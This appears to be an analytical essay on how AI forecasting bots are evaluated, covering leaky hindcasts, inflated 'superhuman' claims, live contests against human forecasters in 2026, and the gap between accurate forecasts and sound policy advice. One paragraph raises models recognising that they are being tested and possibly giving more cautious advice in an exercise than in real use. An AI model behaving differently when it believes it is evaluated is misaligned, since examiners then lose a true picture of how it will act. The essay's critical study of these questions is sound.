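The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no extra training. Its written instructions were to search for news, summarize the facts, weigh the reasons for and against an event, allow for the press's tendency to favor bad and sensational news, and settle on a probability.

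The center tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a crowd forecast. This was meant as a holdout test. The builders believed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and they limited the bot's searches to articles published before a set date. They reported that the bot was 87.7 percent accurate and the crowd 87.0 percent. The bot's 0.7-point lead was only half the stated margin of error of 1.4 points.

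The announcement did not define "accurate". One reader guessed that the word meant the average probability a forecaster gave to what happened, a measure that rewards exaggeration. If an event has an 80 percent chance, an honest forecast of 80 percent scores 68 points on average (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), while a forecast of 100 percent scores 80.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, does not have this flaw. The bot's original forecasts scored 0.0999 and the crowd's 0.0952, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus and others. The bot beat the crowd, scoring 0.0934, only after its builders applied Platt scaling, a formula that makes probabilities more or less extreme. It might turn every 80 percent into 89 percent, for instance. FutureSearch, a company that builds rival bots, suggests in its critique *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*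 that it would be fairer to apply the same adjustment to the crowd's forecasts.

### What outsiders found

Danny Halawi, an AI researcher, ran the center's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, where lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the bot beat that baseline by about as much as it trailed the crowd. Halawi published the result in a social media thread. Readers discussed it under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement's version on the forum LessWrong, and one of them wanted someone else to check it.

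Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information from after the cutoff date the builders had assumed. This included Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of one of the test questions. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting newsletter *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.

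The news search could also have leaked information from after the date limit. One test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. A LessWrong reader searched for that topic with the date limit set to October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when an article was last updated, though he doubted that the tags were reliable. Even unedited old articles can leak information about the outcome, because a search engine may rank an article higher after its prediction comes true.

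Some of the bot's forecasts contradicted each other. It gave Iran a 35 percent chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30 percent chance of having one before 2040, although any weapon before 2030 also counts as one before 2040. A buyer can check for such contradictions in an afternoon, without waiting to see what happens.

The center's page includes no response to Halawi's figures. The closest it comes is a paragraph on limitations, where Phan and colleagues define "superhuman" as about as accurate as a crowd. They accept that the bot does poorly on very recent events and that its probabilities are sometimes inconsistent. They compare it to image-recognition software, which researchers call superhuman even though specially designed pictures can fool it. That comparison might excuse strange answers to trick questions, but it does not excuse a worse average on 324 ordinary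 questions.

As with the CIA's 90 percent figure, the short version spread most widely. A social media thread announcing superhuman forecasts had more than half a million views within two days. The Metaculus team invited the center to enter the bot in a live contest and offered to pay its computing costs.

FutureSearch found similar problems in three other papers from 2024. One, which Tetlock co-wrote, reported that a group of language models was statistically as good as a human crowd on 31 questions. It counted two forecasters as equal if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who answered 50 percent to every question, which gives a score of 0.25, would also have counted as its equal. FutureSearch had an interest in the matter because cheap superhuman bots would have made much of its work obsolete, but readers can check the arithmetic.

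### The problem with testing on the past

In June 2025, Paleka, Goel and colleagues published a broader critique, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They described two groups of problems. Information from after the forecast date can leak into the evaluation, and a good test score may not carry over to real forecasting. They concluded that these flaws cast doubt on claims that language models match or exceed people at forecasting, and called for more rigorous tests.

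Leakage can even come from the choice of questions. Suppose that in 2024 a researcher collects questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" and keeps only those that already have an answer. Nearly every answer will be yes, because a no usually can't be confirmed until 2030. The second problem can arise when a test contains 50 questions that all depend on one election. A bot that guesses the winner will look skilled on all 50.

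Some researchers have tried to prevent leaks in hindcasts. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,417 past questions with a fixed library of 15 million documents, so that bots can do research without using the live internet. Every bot has access to the same material, and the test can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. The fixed library prevents leaks through live web search, but a model may still have learned the outcomes in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that each study list the leaks it could not close.

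These tests are most useful to developers comparing two versions of a bot, since a leak may help both about equally. They are much weaker evidence that a bot outperforms people, because people made their forecasts at the time and the leak could not have helped them.

### Live results in 2026

Some contests avoid this problem by asking about future events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has 500 questions in each round. It generates half from data series, such as economic statistics and counts of conflict events, and takes the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

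Earlier in 2026, superforecasters still led the best language models on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the models would catch up around November. In July, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on the market questions.

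However, the human forecasts in this comparison were old. The superforecasters had made them once, in July 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that they had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. Both objections are fair. The institute had warned that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

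A pseudonymous analyst raised a more basic question. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's opinions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do by simply submitting that price. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
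|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and would have been more accurate if their builders had copied it. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Achen had similarly found that it was hard for bargaining models to beat a weighted average.

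Metaculus has run live contests between bots and its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, since 2024. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the design. The bots get 90 minutes for each question and cannot see the Pros' answers. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots using one set of questions, then compares the team with ten Pros on another set, so luck on the first set cannot inflate the result. The score for a yes-or-no question is:

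100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If an event occurs after the bots gave it 60 percent and the Pros 66 percent, the bots score about −9.5. These are the averages so far:

| Contest | Bots' average score against Pros | Significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
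| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, though Pros held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The quality of the bots also mattered, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

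The gap between the Pros and the bots in the spring contest depends on the measure, as the results for the CIA's bull's-eyes did. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average scores were almost equal.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. On August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares these standings to exhibition matches. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

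Some companies cite investment returns instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch, the critic of 2024, claims to be beating the stock market. An audited trading account would be good evidence of trading skill, but firms whose bots lose money have little reason to report their losses.

### Political questions

These overall scores mix politics with subjects such as sports, climate and company results. One question in the spring contest was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by political scientists who monitor American democracy, looks more closely at politics. It compares three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with the Metaculus crowd on possible threats to democracy, such as the prosecution of a president's opponents.

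The typical AI forecast for 2027 and 2028 was close to the crowd's, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.30 for the rest of 2025 and 2026, mainly because the AI systems and the crowd disagreed about whether some events had already happened.

The AI systems researched thoroughly but were less reliable at judging whether the evidence met a question's exact terms. Sometimes they judged correctly. The crowd gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign within the period. Preseen and FutureSearch gave 100 and 99 percent, because a vice admiral had left active duty and filed to run for Congress within six months, which met the question's terms. But Preseen also gave a 98 percent chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. The crowd gave 3 percent, and Bright Line Watch did not find Preseen's evidence sufficient.

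In the same survey, the AI systems gave a 26 to 42 percent chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive November 2026 races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The crowd put the chance at 17 percent, and political scientists put it at 14 percent after a correction for their past pessimism. This comparison shows only how closely the forecasts agree, but they are on record, so anyone will be able to score their accuracy after the questions for 2025 and 2026 close on December 31, 2026.

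The *Financial Times* ran a narrower test using the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions at past meetings. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

### Use by governments

Outsiders know little about how governments use language models for strategy. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI to bring AI agents into military planning and wargames, starting with the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The announcement emphasized speed and gave no accuracy figure. By contrast, DARPA set numerical targets for the first ICEWS contest.

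Less formal use is even harder to assess, because a conversation with a chatbot can influence a decision without producing a dated forecast that anyone could score. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS, but their use of it does not show how accurate chatbot advice is, because VIEWS is not a language model and does not give political advice.

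### How language models differ from the older systems

The older models contained only the numbers their builders entered, although the builders knew how history had turned out. A language model's training text may include accounts of the events on which it is tested. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a Federal Reserve statement from 2021. The model does not need to infer that inflation is about to rise, because its training text may include articles from 2022 reporting that it did. Instructing the model to ignore such information is not enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between models told to disregard an outcome in their training text and models whose training text did not include it.

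Developers also replace language models within months, and an accuracy record applies to only one version. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus gave many models the same instructions. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, a difference small enough to be chance, so a buyer could not assume that the newer model was better. The ranking of an unchanged model can also shift. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one did in April, after more questions had closed.

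Language models can be tested much faster than earlier systems. The task force needed a decade to collect 21 onsets, while Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions in a single season. But those questions closed within months. If a minister asks a model how an alliance will look in five years, the developer will probably have retired the model before anyone can check its answer.

A model may also treat a question as a possible test, and some recent models have flagged this possibility in their output during safety tests. This probably matters little for live forecasts, since recognizing a test does not reveal next month's news. It matters more for advice, where an examiner might grade a model's recommendation in an invented crisis, much as the Hermanns gave students a disguised version of the 1914 crisis. A model that recognizes the exercise might recommend more caution than it would in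 a real crisis. Reviewing the advice it gives in ordinary use would reduce this problem.

### Why accurate forecasts do not validate advice

A forecast says what will happen. A recommendation also depends on what would have happened otherwise:

Effect of a policy = outcome with the policy − outcome without it

A government can observe only one of these outcomes. Suppose that two advisers assess a series of similar border disputes:

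| | Risk of war after an ultimatum | Risk of war after negotiation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 30% | 10% | Negotiate |
| Adviser B | 5% | 10% | Issue an ultimatum |

The government negotiates in all 50 disputes, and war follows in five. Both advisers forecast a 10 percent risk, so both are perfectly calibrated and have the same Brier score. Yet they give opposite advice, and their records don't show which of them is right.

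It might seem that the record would settle the matter if governments sometimes chose one policy and sometimes the other. But they choose different policies in different situations. In this invented set of 200 ceasefires, governments send peacekeepers mostly after the bitterest wars:

| Fighting resumed | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| After bitter wars | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
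| After milder wars | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All ceasefires | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

If the wars within each group were otherwise alike, peacekeepers cut the risk by ten points in both groups. A system whose only input was whether peacekeepers were present would still forecast a 42 percent risk with them and 28 percent without. Those forecasts would be well calibrated, but an official who took them as advice would decide against sending peacekeepers. A better model would take the type of war into account, but in real cases nobody can be sure that a model includes every difference that matters.

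The same limit applies to human experts. Bright Line Watch asked political scientists to predict how they would rate American democracy in 2032, on a scale from 0 to 100, under each of three possible results of the 2028 presidential election. They predicted a rating of 72 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican without Donald Trump's endorsement won, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement won. At most one of these forecasts can be checked, because at most one of the three results will happen.

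de Neufville argues that a single probability gives a decision maker little help, and that the real promise of AI forecasters is that they can explore many alternatives quickly and explain what would make each outcome more likely. This would be valuable. But most of those alternatives will never happen, so the most useful part of the service is also the part that a forecasting record cannot check.

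Advice also involves values. Two ministers who agree that the risk of war is 10 percent may reasonably choose differently because one cares more about the disputed territory.

### What a buyer should demand

Earlier episodes suggest six demands:

| Demand | Earlier episode | Cost and feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts that an outsider scores | MITRE's scoring of EMBERS | Affordable for questions that close within months |
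| A simple benchmark on the same questions | Achen's averaging result | Almost free |
| A full list of questions and a definition of "accurate" | The CIA's 90 percent figure | Cheap, but secret topics need a cleared reviewer |
| Misses and false alarms at the buyer's own warning level | King and Zeng's audit | Cheap once the forecasts exist |
| A new test when the model changes | The 2019 re-test of the task force's model | A continuing expense |
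| Separate evidence for advice | ICEWS, whose accuracy targets covered only forecasts | Possible only for small decisions that recur |

Live scoring is cheaper than it used to be. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for its spring contest, and the makers of the most successful bots in fall 2025 spent about $1.40 per question on computing. Writing good questions takes more effort. Metaculus had to throw out 30 of its 327 spring questions, and a buyer should also see the list of those 30.

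The spring contest had 99 questions, which gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would take about 830 questions to show that a lead of 1.25 points was real. At 99 questions a season, that would take more than eight seasons, and by then none of the original models would still be in use. A government can realistically find out whether a system is much better or much worse than its own analysts, but not which of two good systems is slightly better.

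Providing a benchmark is the easiest demand to meet, and a seller has no good excuse for refusing. If a question has a market, the benchmark is the market price. If not, the average of a few analysts' written guesses is good enough.

Counting misses and false alarms costs no money, but choosing the warning level may be politically awkward because officials have to write down how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one crisis.

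Nobody can repeat a full live test after every small update. A practical compromise is to run the old and new versions side by side on the next few hundred questions and keep the old one in service until the results are known. The contract would have to require the developer to keep the old version available and announce changes.

Evidence about advice is the hardest to obtain. If a ministry makes the same kind of decision many times, such as which of 60 similar districts should get mediators first, it can choose at random among suitable candidates and compare the results with the system's predictions. But no government will choose at random whether to issue an ultimatum to a nuclear power. For such decisions, officials can check the facts and reasoning in the advice, but they should not treat a record of accurate forecasts as proof that the advice is sound.

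### The alternative of unscored human advisers

A government that rejects an AI system because its validation is incomplete will usually turn to human advisers whose accuracy has been tested less well. Few ministers know how often their advisers have been right, and Tetlock found that experts misremember their own forecasts. In 2024, FutureSearch disputed claims that AI systems had superhuman accuracy, but it was still fairly confident that they could do better than average human forecasters, and sometimes better than experienced ones. On short-term questions like those Metaculus scores, a leading system from 2026 therefore deserves more weight than the opinion of an adviser with no track record.

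Phan and colleagues warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and a published score may make this worse. Human advisers may have secret information that a model lacks, and they can lose their jobs for bad advice. If several ministries consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas independent advisers might disagree.

Governments can use both human judgment and language models. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which help from a language model improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. Scoring past forecasts also makes human judgment more useful. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compared political scientists' predictions with what happened. Bright Line Watch now uses that kind of record to correct its experts' forecasts, which tend to be too pessimistic. A ministry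 could do the same if its advisers wrote down a probability for each question before seeing the machine's answer.
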